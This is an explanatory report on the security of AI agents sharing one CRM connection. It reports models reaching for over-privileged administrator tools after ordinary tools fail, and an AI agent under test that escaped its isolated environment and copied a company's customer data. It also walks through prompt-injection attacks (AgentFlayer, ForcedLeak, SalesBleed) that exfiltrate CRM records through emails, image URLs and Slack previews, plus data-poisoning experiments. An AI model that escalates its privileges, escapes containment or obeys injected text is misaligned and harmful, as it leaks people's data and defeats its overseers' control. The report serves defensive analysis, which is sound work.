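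The poster asked how to restrict each user to the records they were allowed to see. The one reply suggested a Microsoft search connector setting that shows results only to people with access to the source. The poster was describing a test system and inferred the cause without proving it. But the reported behavior is what Salesforce's permission model should produce, because the requests came from an administrator's account and Salesforce applied that account's permissions.

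Some products offer this behaviour deliberately. On Glean's platform, a builder can attach an approved service credential to an agent, and everybody who runs the agent gets the same permissions. The advantage is that the agent works the same way for everyone. Glean also logs the person or schedule that started each run, which solves part of the accountability problem. Logging doesn't limit what a person can learn from the agent, so the administrator has to choose a credential whose data every user is allowed to see.

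### When other people read the answer

Data can leak even when an agent uses the right person's permissions. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells a scenario from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in. A chief financial officer (CFO) puts an agent in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, and connects it with her own credentials. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent retrieves the budget and executive salary schedules, which the CFO is allowed to open, and posts its answer in the channel, where everyone can now read the chief executive's salary.

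The access check worked for the CFO, whose credentials retrieved the data, but no check covered the analyst or the other people in the channel. Per-user sign-in would stop the analyst from borrowing the CFO's access. Even then, the CFO could ask the same question herself, and the agent would post the answer to the same readers.

Kolhe proposes that the agent retrieve only data that every reader may see, which is the intersection of the readers' permissions. A shared identity instead has the union of the permissions its agents need. In the example company, suppose the commission agent posts to a channel whose only members are a sales manager and a support clerk. The manager may see all the contact, account, deal and pay fields, and the clerk may see all the case and contact fields. The seven contact fields are the only ones both may see, so the agent could safely post only those 7 of the 30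 fields its account can open.

The commission agent needs the two pay fields for its job, and they are not among those seven. An administrator could therefore remove all of the agent's excess access without stopping this leak.

Kolhe's proposal would prevent this, but the intersection of permissions can only shrink as a channel gains members, so an agent in a company-wide channel might be able to post almost nothing. People who join later can often read old messages that the agent wrote for a smaller audience. The method also depends on accurate permissions, as Kolhe acknowledges. If both the manager and the clerk still have old permissions to see pay data, the calculation will treat the data as safe to post. Kolhe works on agent security at Okta, which sells software of this kind, but the gap between retrieving data and showing it to others doesn't depend on any vendor's product.

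### How often agents choose more power than they need

Salesforce points out that a traditional integration can do only what a defined programming interface exposes, while an outside agent receives all of its user's access and works out how to use it. Excess access does less harm if it goes unused. That is a fair expectation with conventional software, but with an agent it depends partly on the model's choices.

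*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested those choices in eleven language models. The researchers built 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, including business, databases and healthcare. Each task came with six tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones. Any of the six could complete the task alone, so a model never needed the more powerful tools. Human reviewers and two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, checked this before the tests began. GPT-5.2 was also one of the eleven models tested.

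The researchers also simulated temporary faults. Each ordinary tool returned an error, such as a lost connection, on a model's first call but worked if the model tried again. The powerful tools worked immediately. A model had up to five turns, and the researchers counted a task as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool before it had tried every ordinary one.

Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. Two small models had the highest rates, Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In the business tasks, rates ranged from zero for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 61.8% for Qwen3-8B. In tasks that tested whether a model would retrieve or expose more data than necessary, rates ranged from 1.0% to 54.5%.

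GPT-5.2 chose powerful tools much more often after ordinary tools failed. It chose one straight away in only 5 tasks, less than 1% of the total. It did so in another 13 tasks after one ordinary tool failed and in 35 more after two failed, which brought the total to 53 tasks, or just under 10%. In another case, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, had to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned an error with an instruction to retry, but the model instead called an administrator's tool that forced the enrolment through without the usual checks.

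Every ordinary tool failed once in the test, so these rates describe how agents behave after a failure, not in normal operation. For a model like GPT-5.2, reliable tools would probably remove most of the problem. The test was also a simulation with a small set of interchangeable tools, and newer models have since replaced the strongest models tested. For a company with shared access, the most useful finding is that an agent can behave well in a demonstration and then try to use broader permissions when a tool stops responding.

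General safety training did not reliably prevent this. A model can learn to refuse harmful requests without learning to prefer the weaker of two permitted tools. When Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse such requests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Instructions to prefer low-privilege tools and retry them before switching helped, but less so after a tool had failed. Training aimed at the problem worked better, reducing the share of tasks in which Qwen3-8B unnecessarily used a powerful tool from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss on general tests. By contrast, an agent whose account lacks the higher privileges cannot use them, whichever tool it chooses.

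## How one weakly configured agent exposes the shared connection

An attacker can make an agent misuse its access. On a shared connection, it hardly matters which agent, because the CRM checks the same service identity whichever one calls. An attacker who wants the example company's pay data can therefore ignore a carefully built commission agent and target whichever of the five agents is easiest to compromise.

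If each agent had its own identity with only the access it needs, someone who took control of agent i could open at most Nᵢ. On the shared identity the limit is A for every agent, so control of the lead-ranking agent gives access to 30 fields instead of 6. Stricter sign-in or better instructions on the commission agent don't change this, because an attacker can still reach the pay fields through the least protected agent on the connection. Each added agent also increases the chance that at least one is weakly configured.

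Whether a hijacked agent exposes everything the shared account can reach depends on the agent's tools. A hijacked model can make only the calls its agent's software offers. If the lead-ranking agent has a single tool that returns six lead fields, an attacker can't get pay data through it, even though the account can open pay fields. If the agent has a general tool that searches any type of record, the account's permissions are the only limit. Builders have a good reason to choose general tools, since one can replace dozens of narrow ones.

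### What each weak setting adds

Several of the settings on Microsoft's list of misconfigurations help an attacker at different points.

If an agent requires no sign-in, an outsider can talk to it, learn what it does and which tools it has, and try again when a request fails. An agent that answers email from any sender gives an attacker the same opportunity.

If an agent reads text from strangers, an attacker without direct access to the agent can leave an instruction in a web form and wait for an employee to ask the agent about that submission. Requiring sign-in doesn't prevent this, because the employee who asks is a legitimate user.

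An agent that can choose who it emails gives the attacker a way to receive the data. A builder can prevent this by fixing the recipient, for example to the customer named on the case. But anyone can become a customer and open a case, so the builder also has to limit what the agent may send.

Missing instructions matter less than the other three because they don't give anyone access or send data out. But without instructions, the model chooses its own steps, and there is no written task to make a search for pay data look out of place. Even good instructions are a weak defense against prompt injection.

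### Outside text, sensitive data and a way out

Willison (2025) describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The danger comes from having all three in one agent. Each is ordinary by itself. For example, a support agent has to read what customers write, and a commission agent has to read pay data.

An agent can send data out without an email tool. If its answer includes an image, the user's browser fetches the image from whatever address the agent wrote. An attacker who gets the agent to put CRM data into that address receives the data as soon as the browser requests the image. Security researchers call such attacks "zero-click" because the user doesn't have to click anything.

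Here is how the three parts fall in the example company if each agent has only the data it needs:

| Agent | Text from outsiders | Data it needs | Possible way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead ranking | Yes, from web forms | Leads | Images and links in answers |
| Support reply | Yes, from customers | Cases and contacts | Email, images and links |
| Renewal forecast | Little | Accounts and deals | Images and links in answers |
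| Commission | Little | Accounts, deals and pay | Images and links in answers |
| Data cleaning | Some, in contact details | Contacts and accounts | Images and links in answers |

The agent that needs pay data reads little outside text. The lead-ranking and support-reply agents read the most outside text and don't need pay data, but the shared identity lets them open pay fields anyway. Both now have the full combination, though neither agent's builder asked for it.

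Sharing can also bring outside text to agents that would otherwise see little of it. All five agents can open leads, so an instruction submitted through a web form could affect the commission agent if a manager's question led it to search them. Because the shared identity can also edit accounts and contacts, a hijacked lead-ranking agent with a suitable tool could copy the instruction into an account record, where the renewal-forecast agent might read it the next morning.

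### The agent that emailed customer records

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, demonstrated the full combination in 2025. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a replica of a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Microsoft had presented McKinsey's agent as a model example on its YouTube channel. The replica monitored an email inbox, forwarded customers' requests to the right employee and looked up missing details with a tool that could fetch Salesforce records.

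Any email to the inbox started the agent, and no employee took part at any stage of the attack. The researchers first sent emails that got the agent to disclose the names of its files and tools. They then used those names in another email to get the full contents of a file that listed account owners. The file had only about ten rows, but Zenity estimated that the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time. A further email got the agent to retrieve Salesforce records and send them to the attacker's address.

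Zenity describes this as taking the company's entire CRM, but each reply contained dozens of records, as many as one email could hold, so an attacker would have needed many messages to empty a large database. The agent needed details of only one customer at a time, so its access was still far broader than its job required. Because a stranger's email started the agent, that access must have come from a credential stored with the connection, not from a signed-in employee. The five-agent company's connection works the same way.

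The researchers reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 reward. It didn't give Zenity details of the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested it was mainly a filter that recognises injected instructions. The original emails no longer worked, though Zenity Labs warned that an attacker could reword them in too many ways for any filter to catch. Such a filter also doesn't change the Salesforce connection or its permissions.

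The demonstration used a Salesforce sandbox and no real customer's data, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. Zenity has a commercial interest in alarming results, but Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls Zenity's report "sobering reading", even though its writer, a practitioner, admits to an instinctive suspicion of reports from security researchers.

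The number of real agents with the same weakness is harder to judge. SecurityWeek reports that researchers found over 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that engage with the internet. CX Today puts the figure at over 3,500 and repeats Zenity's warning that they are open to similar attacks. But outsiders can't necessarily hijack an agent just because they can contact it, and neither count shows how many of the agents had access to a CRM.

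### ForcedLeak

In September 2025 the security company Noma published an attack on Agentforce that started with a web form. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns each submission to a company's public form into a lead in the CRM. The Hacker News (2025) lists the steps:

1. The attacker submits the form with an instruction in its description field.
2. An employee later asks Agentforce, in the normal way, to process the lead.
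3. The agent carries out both the employee's request and the hidden instruction.
4. It searches the CRM for sensitive information about leads.
5. The information leaves in a request for an image on a domain the attacker controls.

Salesforce guarded against the last step by letting its pages load content only from a list of approved domains. But one of those domains had expired, and anybody could buy it for as little as $5. Noma carried out the attack without buying access to Salesforce or stealing a password. The attack affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead turned on, and Noma gave it a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

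Salesforce recovered the domain and began to enforce a list of trusted web addresses, called Trusted URLs, on its agents' output. It described the list as "a crucial defense-in-depth control", meaning an extra layer that limits the harm after an injection has succeeded, and expected it to "ensure no malicious links are called or generated".

ForcedLeak shows that outside text can control an agent inside a CRM, but it is weaker evidence about the risk of excess access. The stolen information was about leads, and an agent that processes leads has to read it, so giving that agent a separate, narrow identity would not have protected the information.

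### SalesBleed

A year later Zenity found a way around the new safeguard. It reported the problems to Salesforce on 1 June 2026 and published them on 24 September under the name SalesBleed. The attack again began with a Web-to-Lead form and an employee who asked Agentforce about the resulting lead. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes how the agent this time read accounts as well as leads and put company names, deal sizes and email addresses into an image URL.

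Trusted URLs should have blocked that address, but the check mishandled some domain endings and special characters. Agentforce could tell the employee that it had blocked the content even though the request containing the data had already gone out. The researchers found a second way to get data out through Slack, which automatically contacts any address in a message to prepare a preview, so when the agent posted a link, Slack sent the data.

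A third flaw let the agent reply in Slack discussions without asking the employee to confirm and without clearly showing who had started the action. An outsider could use this to send phishing messages to staff from the company's trusted agent. The planted lead also stayed in the CRM, so every later question about it could trigger the instruction again. On a shared connection, those questions could come from users of any agent that can open leads.

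Agentforce's General CRM subagent answered these requests using a general tool called Query Records. According to Zenity's report, quoted in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026), the attacker could have asked for "anything the subagent's Query Records tool can reach". In a typical setup, that includes contacts as well as accounts. Of the three cases, this is the strongest evidence for the weakest-agent argument, because a lead from a stranger exposed records unrelated to it.

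The accounts of SalesBleed differ on whose permissions the agent used. Antipov writes that the agent could open records the employee was permitted to open. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, a Japanese news report, describes the permissions as the agent's own. Neither account mentions several agents sharing one identity.

The sources also differ on the date of the fix. Poireault reports that Salesforce fully fixed the Trusted URLs flaw on 18 August and that this resolved the issues. Antipov and 三村 report that Zenity confirmed that fix on 19 August, clearer labels on Slack messages on 20 August, and the repair of the whole chain only by 21 September. The September date is more plausible for the whole chain, because the Trusted URLs fix would not have made the agent ask before posting in Slack. Sensitive Slack actions now require the user's confirmation by default.

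### Agents that recruit or create other agents

An attacker may be able to use a weak agent that lacks the right tools by having it recruit one that has them. In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security for business software, reported that ServiceNow's Now Assist agents could recruit one another by default. When a builder published an agent, the platform put it in the same team as other agents and let them discover it. A user with few privileges could plant text in a record, and a harmless agent that later read the record could recruit a more powerful one to change data or send it out. The second agent then acted with the privileges of whoever had started the first, normally an employee with more access than the attacker.

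Limiting an agent's tools offers less protection when the agent can recruit other agents. A lead-ranking agent with one tool is fairly safe alone, but much less so if it can pass a request to the data-cleaning agent. AppOmni's attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection turned on. ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. Customers who want to prevent recruitment therefore have to put agents in separate teams or require a person to supervise the powerful ones.

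In July 2026 researchers described an attack called AgentForger, in which the attacker creates the weak agent. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, reports that the attack could begin with a single phishing link. The forged agent gained access to applications that the victim had already connected. A company that had checked all its existing agents could still lose data this way, because any new agent could use those connections.

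Agents can also be exposed to each other through the platform they run on. That same month, *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described how researchers with only one edit permission in Google's AI platform could use one compromised agent to take over every other agent in the same project. Because the project is the boundary the agents share, separate CRM accounts would not isolate them from an attacker who could control them all.

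### From one agent to a fleet

The three main cases are researchers' demonstrations. Each involved a single agent, and at least one took place in a test environment. None of these cases shows an attacker using a weak agent to steal from a whole fleet of agents that share one service identity. 三村 found no public evidence that anyone had used SalesBleed in a real attack.

Capsule Security disclosed two flaws in Copilot Studio and Agentforce in 2026. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), classifies them as exploited in practice, but this classification is probably based on a working demonstration rather than an attack. An AI system generated the entry, which attributes the discovery to Capsule and names no victim.

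The weakest-agent argument rests on experiments and a deduction. The experiments show that outsiders can control an agent through text and that a controlled agent with a general tool can retrieve data unrelated to its task. The deduction, which follows from how a CRM checks access, is that five agents on one account all have that account's permissions. The argument would fail for an agent that has only narrow tools and can't recruit other agents, or if the CRM received each user's identity instead of the shared one.

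These demonstrations can't show how often such attacks succeed, because the researchers chose their targets, could try as often as they liked and published what worked. The absence of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because the attacks can be hard to spot. SalesBleed sent the data out in an ordinary request for an image, and on a shared connection the CRM's log would show only the usual account reading records it was allowed to read.

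### Why a patch leaves the reach unchanged

The vendors' fixes target different stages of the attack. Microsoft's 2025 filter is meant to keep the instruction from reaching the model. Trusted URLs is meant to keep data from leaving in a link or image, and confirmation in Slack lets an employee stop a message. Each of these can defeat a working attack, and a company should install them promptly. But the account can still open the same records afterwards, so the next attacker needs only new wording or another way to get the data out.

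Researchers have regularly found new ways to get data out of AI products. Zenity traces the image technique to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger used it against Microsoft's Bing. In June 2025 the security group Aim Labs published EchoLeak, in which an email made Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, leak data. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more zero-click ways to get data out of Copilot.

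Even a fix for a known flaw may be incomplete. Capsule's attack on Copilot Studio used text that an outsider entered in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, but Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that the patch did not fully stop data from leaving. In response to Capsule's Agentforce finding, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described", and it made human confirmation the default for actions that send email. That reply is accurate but fairly narrow, since SalesBleed later used images and Slack.

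PromptArmor, which assesses the security of AI products, says that Trusted URLs removes untrusted addresses from an agent's answers, but the agent's tool calls need other defences, such as human approval. An employee can only reject an action that the software shows her before it happens, and in the SalesBleed demonstration the employee's browser loaded an image without asking her.

Narrower access, by contrast, doesn't depend on predicting how an attacker will get data out. If the lead-ranking agent had its own identity, with access to only six lead fields, an attacker who found a new method could still take only those fields. He could take them for every lead, as ForcedLeak showed, so the company would still need controls on what leaves the agent.

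## How a fault in the connector reaches every agent at once

Narrow access limits what a hijacked agent can take, but it doesn't protect agents from a fault in something they share. The example company's five agents get their data from one CRM, through one connector, with one credential. If the data is false, someone steals the credential, or the connection stops working, all five can fail on the same day, however carefully their builders configured them. Engineers call several failures with one common cause a correlated failure.

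### False records in a shared source

An attacker can mislead an agent with false facts as well as with the false instructions used in prompt injection. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a knowledge graph, a database that stores items as nodes and the relationships between them as links. The graph, which was in everyday use, had about 42 million nodes and described a large body of software. AI agents queried it through MCP to find out, for example, which functions call which others.

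The agents' tools reached the graph through a shared database session that didn't enforce separate permissions for each user. Anyone signed in through MCP could therefore change the graph as well as read it. An attacker didn't need access to any agent, its instructions or the MCP server's software.

In the main test, which concerned SQL injection, the researchers added three nodes to the graph and linked them in a chain: a function that receives a user's request, a function that cleans the input, and a function that runs the database query. The cleaning function didn't exist in the real software. Before the change, an agent found nothing in the graph and said it couldn't confirm that the input was cleaned. Afterwards, it followed the invented chain and concluded that the risk "appears to be mitigated".

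The researchers gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a query tool that returned the same false entries. They asked each model 30 times whether SQL injection was mitigated. One of the 270 trials timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in the other 269. The rates were the same when the researchers repeated the test with a live database that contained the false entries. In another scenario, involving a fake software package, the models accepted the false information in all 270 trials.

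The 269 include six answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that raters first marked as mixed because the model added caveats. The researchers counted them as acceptance because the model still concluded that the risk was mitigated. Without those six, Sonnet's rate falls to 80% and the other eight models stay at 100%.

The wording of the question made a much bigger difference. When the researchers asked three of the models to analyse the function's security in general, acceptance fell to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5-mini and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions the most common way for agents to query such a graph, but they give no usage figures.

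The false entries also had to be plausible. Three models rejected every entry with an obviously suspicious name. They accepted 15% to 32% of entries with reasonable names but another flaw, such as the wrong file extension, and every entry that followed the graph's naming conventions. When the researchers planted insecure code as recommended practice, the models accepted it in at most 20% of trials, because they recognised the code as bad whatever the graph contained.

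### Why a mix of models may not help

A company might run its agents on models from several suppliers so that a weakness in one model doesn't affect every agent. This would have made almost no difference on the yes-or-no question, because the error was in the data. The nine models reached the same wrong answer because each reasoned sensibly from the same false record.

A mix might help more with open questions, where acceptance ranged from 3% to 55%. Even then, a model that didn't accept the claim had often just hedged, without detecting the forgery.

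The researchers tested agents one at a time, so the experiment doesn't directly show several agents failing together. But if each agent accepts a false record nearly every time, several agents that look up that record will nearly always be wrong together. The experiment also doesn't show that AI agents are unusually gullible, because it had no human comparison group. A security analyst who saw the same entries might have believed them too.

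GPT-5.1 rejected the false claim in every trial when the data appeared in the user's message, but accepted it in every trial when a tool returned the same data. A company that tests its agents by pasting bad records into a chat could therefore wrongly conclude that they are safe.

### What the defences achieved

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also examined ways to prevent or detect the attack:

| Defence | Result |
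|---|---|
| Make the agents' database session read-only | Stops changes through MCP but not by other routes |
| Add a second tool that searches the source code | Acceptance fell from 100% to 0% for two models and 25% for a third |
| Ask the model whether an attacker could have planted the specific node | Three models caught the forgery in 96.7% to 100% of trials |
| Ask the model to review its evidence critically | Models doubted true data as often as false data |
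| Instruct the model to verify everything its tools return | No measurable effect |
| Show the model the graph before and after the change | Exposed new nodes but not altered properties of existing ones |
| Log every change | Not tested; could reveal a false entry only after the event |

Read-only access is the strongest of these defenses against the attack studied in the paper. The paper reports no trials of it, but none are needed, because a read-only session can't alter the graph. It is easy to set up and works with any model. But an agent that has to edit records can't use it, and an attacker could still change the graph through the process that loads data into it.

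The second tool worked because it gave the agent an independent source. To plant a false function in the source code, an attacker has to get past reviews that the graph doesn't have. Two tools that read the same CRM would return the same false record, so a company that relies on this defence has to check that the sources are separate. The test ran only ten trials per model, and the code search always returned a clear "not found".

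Asking about a specific forgery is less useful than its results suggest, because somebody has to suspect the right record first. The researchers' tool also returned the same data whatever the model asked for, which may have made the forgery easier to notice. Without a question about a specific forgery, the models couldn't tell true data from false. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, raised doubts in every trial, whether the data was true or false.

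### An honest mistake can spread the same way

In another version of the attack, the researchers changed the properties of an existing function, rather than adding nodes, so that it appeared to have passed a security review. Three models accepted the new values in 96.6% to 100% of trials, even when they could see the old values beside them, because such updates are normal in software development.

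A mistaken edit by a company's own agent would look just as normal. Suppose the data-cleaning agent is supposed to fill in missing account owners, but a badly written rule makes it replace the owner on 2,000 accounts. The next morning, the renewal-forecast agent assigns those customers to the wrong salespeople, and the commission agent credits the wrong people. Their builders could search both agents for a fault and find nothing, and the CRM's log wouldn't show which agent made the edit.

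If each agent had its own identity, the log would show that the data-cleaning agent made the edit, and the other four agents couldn't make such an edit. But the data-cleaning agent would still have permission to change account owners, because that is its job.

A bug in the connector could have the same effect without any change to the CRM. If an update made the connector drop the currency from deal values, the renewal-forecast and commission agents would both treat yen as dollars. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues didn't test accidents like this, and a CRM differs from a graph of software, but their experiment suggests that agents are unlikely to notice a plausible error in data their tools return.

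### How thieves took Drift's credentials

An attacker who hijacks an agent can act only through that agent's tools, but someone who steals the connection's credential can call the CRM directly. Narrow tools, careful instructions and a confirmation step in the agent's software don't restrict those direct calls, so the thief can use everything the account's permissions allow, which in the example company means all 30 fields.

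A large theft of this kind took place in August 2025. Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Customers connected Drift to Salesforce and other systems with OAuth tokens, which Drift stored. According to The Hacker News (2025), the thieves got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, and downloaded material. Between March and June they explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. They later entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took its customers' tokens.

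Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August. The thieves first counted the accounts, deals, users and cases in a company's Salesforce system, then exported large volumes of data. One query published in the report requested up to 10,000 cases.

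The thieves then searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google believes collecting these credentials was their main purpose. If a customer had typed a password into a support case, the thieves could use it to enter a system that Drift had never been connected to.

Salesloft at first indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google reported that the thieves had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

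Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) mentions only possible access to "a small number" of customers' data. Both statements may be true, because Google counted potentially affected organisations and 700 could be a small share of Salesforce's customers. Neither figure shows how many companies lost data.

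Google and Salesforce both say the thieves didn't exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Salesforce accepted the stolen tokens because they were valid. But Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that the company's security controls stopped attackers who tried to use its stolen Drift token.

The common cause in this case was a supplier's store of tokens, which affected hundreds of companies at once rather than making several agents fail inside one company.

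### Later thefts from Gainsight and Klue

Within months, attackers carried out a similar theft through Gainsight, which makes software that helps companies keep their customers. They compromised Gainsight, stole its customers' tokens and used them to enter Salesforce systems. Okta, which also used the software, dates the attack from late October 2025, and Salesforce announced the problem on 19 November. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Google's researchers saw hackers linked to the ShinyHunters group compromising tokens.

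The counts again differ widely. Particle.news' *Salesforce Revokes Gainsight App Tokens After Suspected OAuth Abuse* gives Google's figure of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce systems, while Nudge Security (2025) reports that on 21 November Gainsight knew of only three affected organisations. Gainsight's figure was an early count of known victims, whereas Google's included any organisation whose system the thieves might have entered.

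A *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, which regulates American brokers, describes a June 2026 attack on Klue, a company that sells information about competitors to sales teams. The attackers used one service-account credential to enter Klue's systems and steal customers' tokens for Salesforce and at least eight other platforms, including Slack, Google Drive and Zoom. They then used the tokens to copy CRM data in bulk with automated scripts.

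ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026) cites the security company Huntress, which traced the attackers' entry to an old testing credential that was no longer in use. Abandoned agents leave behind credentials of this kind. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that investigators couldn't establish how the attackers first obtained an access token used in the attack.

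### One secret for every ServiceNow customer

The Drift thieves had to copy each customer's token. A ServiceNow flaw that AppOmni named BodySnatcher was worse in one respect, because the same secret worked for every customer.

Outside chat services and agents can send messages to ServiceNow through an interface, where each integration identifies itself with a secret. AppOmni found that the integrations ServiceNow had added for AI agents came with the same secret in every customer's system. Anyone who learned it from one system could use it in any other where those integrations were active.

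The secret gave no special privileges by itself, but the integrations also accepted an email address as proof of a user's identity, without a password or a second sign-in step. An outsider with the secret could therefore impersonate anyone whose email address they knew and start AI agents with that person's permissions. In AppOmni's demonstration, an agent created a new account with full administrator rights.

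AppOmni reported the problem on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. ServiceNow also removed a powerful example agent, supplied to its customers, that AppOmni had used in the demonstration. TechInformed notes that the fix came months before the flaw became public. Customers who ran ServiceNow on their own servers had to install the update themselves. The official vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, lists no known exploitation.

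An Entra blueprint's credential has a similar weakness on a smaller scale, since it can sign in as any agent created from that blueprint.

### A weak credential on one internal tool

The most recent case involved a single tool rather than many agents. WorkOS sells software that other companies use to manage sign-ins and permissions. Its sales and customer teams looked up accounts in an internal tool. The tool combined data from the CRM, customer support and communication systems. On 30 October 2026, somebody copied records from it in bulk.

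WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) identifies four gaps in the tool's protection:

- Anyone on the internet could send requests to it.
- It accepted a predictable credential that developers had meant only for use on their own machines.
- It didn't limit how many requests a caller could make.
- WorkOS's monitoring didn't detect the intrusion in time.

The first confirmed access was on 25 October. WorkOS discovered it five days later, after the copying had ended, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of one of the connected systems.

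The intruder was an AI agent. A security researcher was testing its hacking ability when it escaped its isolated environment and found the tool. The researcher came forward after WorkOS published its first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). An independent forensics firm confirmed the researcher's account of the intrusion. The researcher also told WorkOS that they had deleted the data and shared it with nobody.

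The stolen data included names, phone numbers, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. WorkOS found no evidence that the agent had entered its production services. The agent didn't have to break into the CRM and the support systems separately, because the tool already had access to them. WorkOS had to repair the tool and also revoke or replace the credentials for the services connected to it. A weak credential on a connector that serves several agents would likewise expose every system the connector is linked to.

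### When the connection stops working

Agents that share a connection can also fail together without any false data or theft. The connector normally renews its temporary access token automatically. If renewal fails, perhaps because the IT department has disabled the account of the employee who set up the connection, every agent that uses the connection stops working.

Request limits can have the same effect. Suppose the CRM accepts 10,000 calls an hour from the shared account, and the data-cleaning agent makes a separate call for each of 12,000 contacts. Once those calls use up the hour's allowance, the support-reply agent can't look up a case until the next hour begins. Separate accounts would prevent this only if the CRM applied the limit to each account rather than to the whole company.

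A changed field name can be harder to notice than an outage. If an administrator renames the field for a customer's renewal date, a connector that still requests the old name may return an error, which somebody will probably investigate. Or it may return an empty value, and the renewal-forecast agent could then falsely report that no contracts are due for renewal.

Errors can also change how agents behave. In tests by Yang and colleagues, some models switched to more powerful tools after an ordinary tool failed once. A fault in a shared connector would cause errors for every agent that uses it at about the same time, and several might look for another way to finish their work.

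The causes of these outages can be hard to predict from an agent's own settings. On 24 July 2026, customers could not connect to the MCP service for Salesforce's marketing product for about six hours. Salesforce traced the failure to the shutdown of a related service, which removed network access that the MCP service also used. Saltzer and Schroeder warn against this kind of hidden dependence in their principle of least common mechanism.

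### Outages caused by emergency revocation

A company can also cause an outage deliberately. When an administrator learns that someone has stolen a credential, she should revoke it quickly. But if five agents use the credential, revoking it stops all five, including those whose work the company needs that day. If she sets up new credentials first, the thief keeps access in the meantime.

The Drift and Gainsight thefts show how long such an interruption can last:

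| Connection | Cut off | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| Drift to Salesforce | 28 August 2025, after token revocation on 20 August | Still disabled on 7 September |
| Other Salesloft products to Salesforce | 28 August 2025 | From 7 September |
| Gainsight to Salesforce | 20 November 2025 | From 10 December |
| Gainsight to HubSpot | 20 November 2025 | 18 December |
| Gainsight to Zendesk | 21 November 2025 | 25 December |

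The thieves had used only some of these connections. Salesforce disabled Drift and, later the same day, every other Salesloft product. Salesloft's log of the outage, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), notes that investigators had found no malicious activity in those other products. HubSpot, another CRM supplier, likewise removed Gainsight's application from its marketplace as a precaution, although nobody had seen suspicious activity there.

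These decisions were reasonable, because neither Salesforce nor HubSpot could yet know how far the thieves had got. But they show that separate credentials don't always keep an outage small. A company could have given each Salesloft product its own account and still had them all cut off, because Salesforce blocked the supplier as a whole.

A revoked connection can look like an ordinary fault to the software that depends on it. Salesloft first logged reports of disconnects and sync errors, then identified Salesforce's decision as the cause almost three hours later. Users of other products saw the effects too. Orum's *Salesforce and Salesloft* (2025) warned customers that they might see errors even though Orum's own connection to Salesloft still worked.

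The extent of an outage depends on how much of the software needs live data from the CRM. *Salesforce–Gainsight Connected App Incident* (revathimenon, 2025), a post on Gainsight's customer forum, lists data synchronisation, the product's renewal centre, and any rule or report that used Salesforce records among the things that stopped working. Functions that used only Gainsight's own data continued. The post advised customers to pause workflows that relied on Salesforce data and to load urgently needed data by another route.

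That advice also applies to agents. An agent that keeps answering from an old copy of the CRM can do more harm than one that stops, because its users may not realise the data is out of date.

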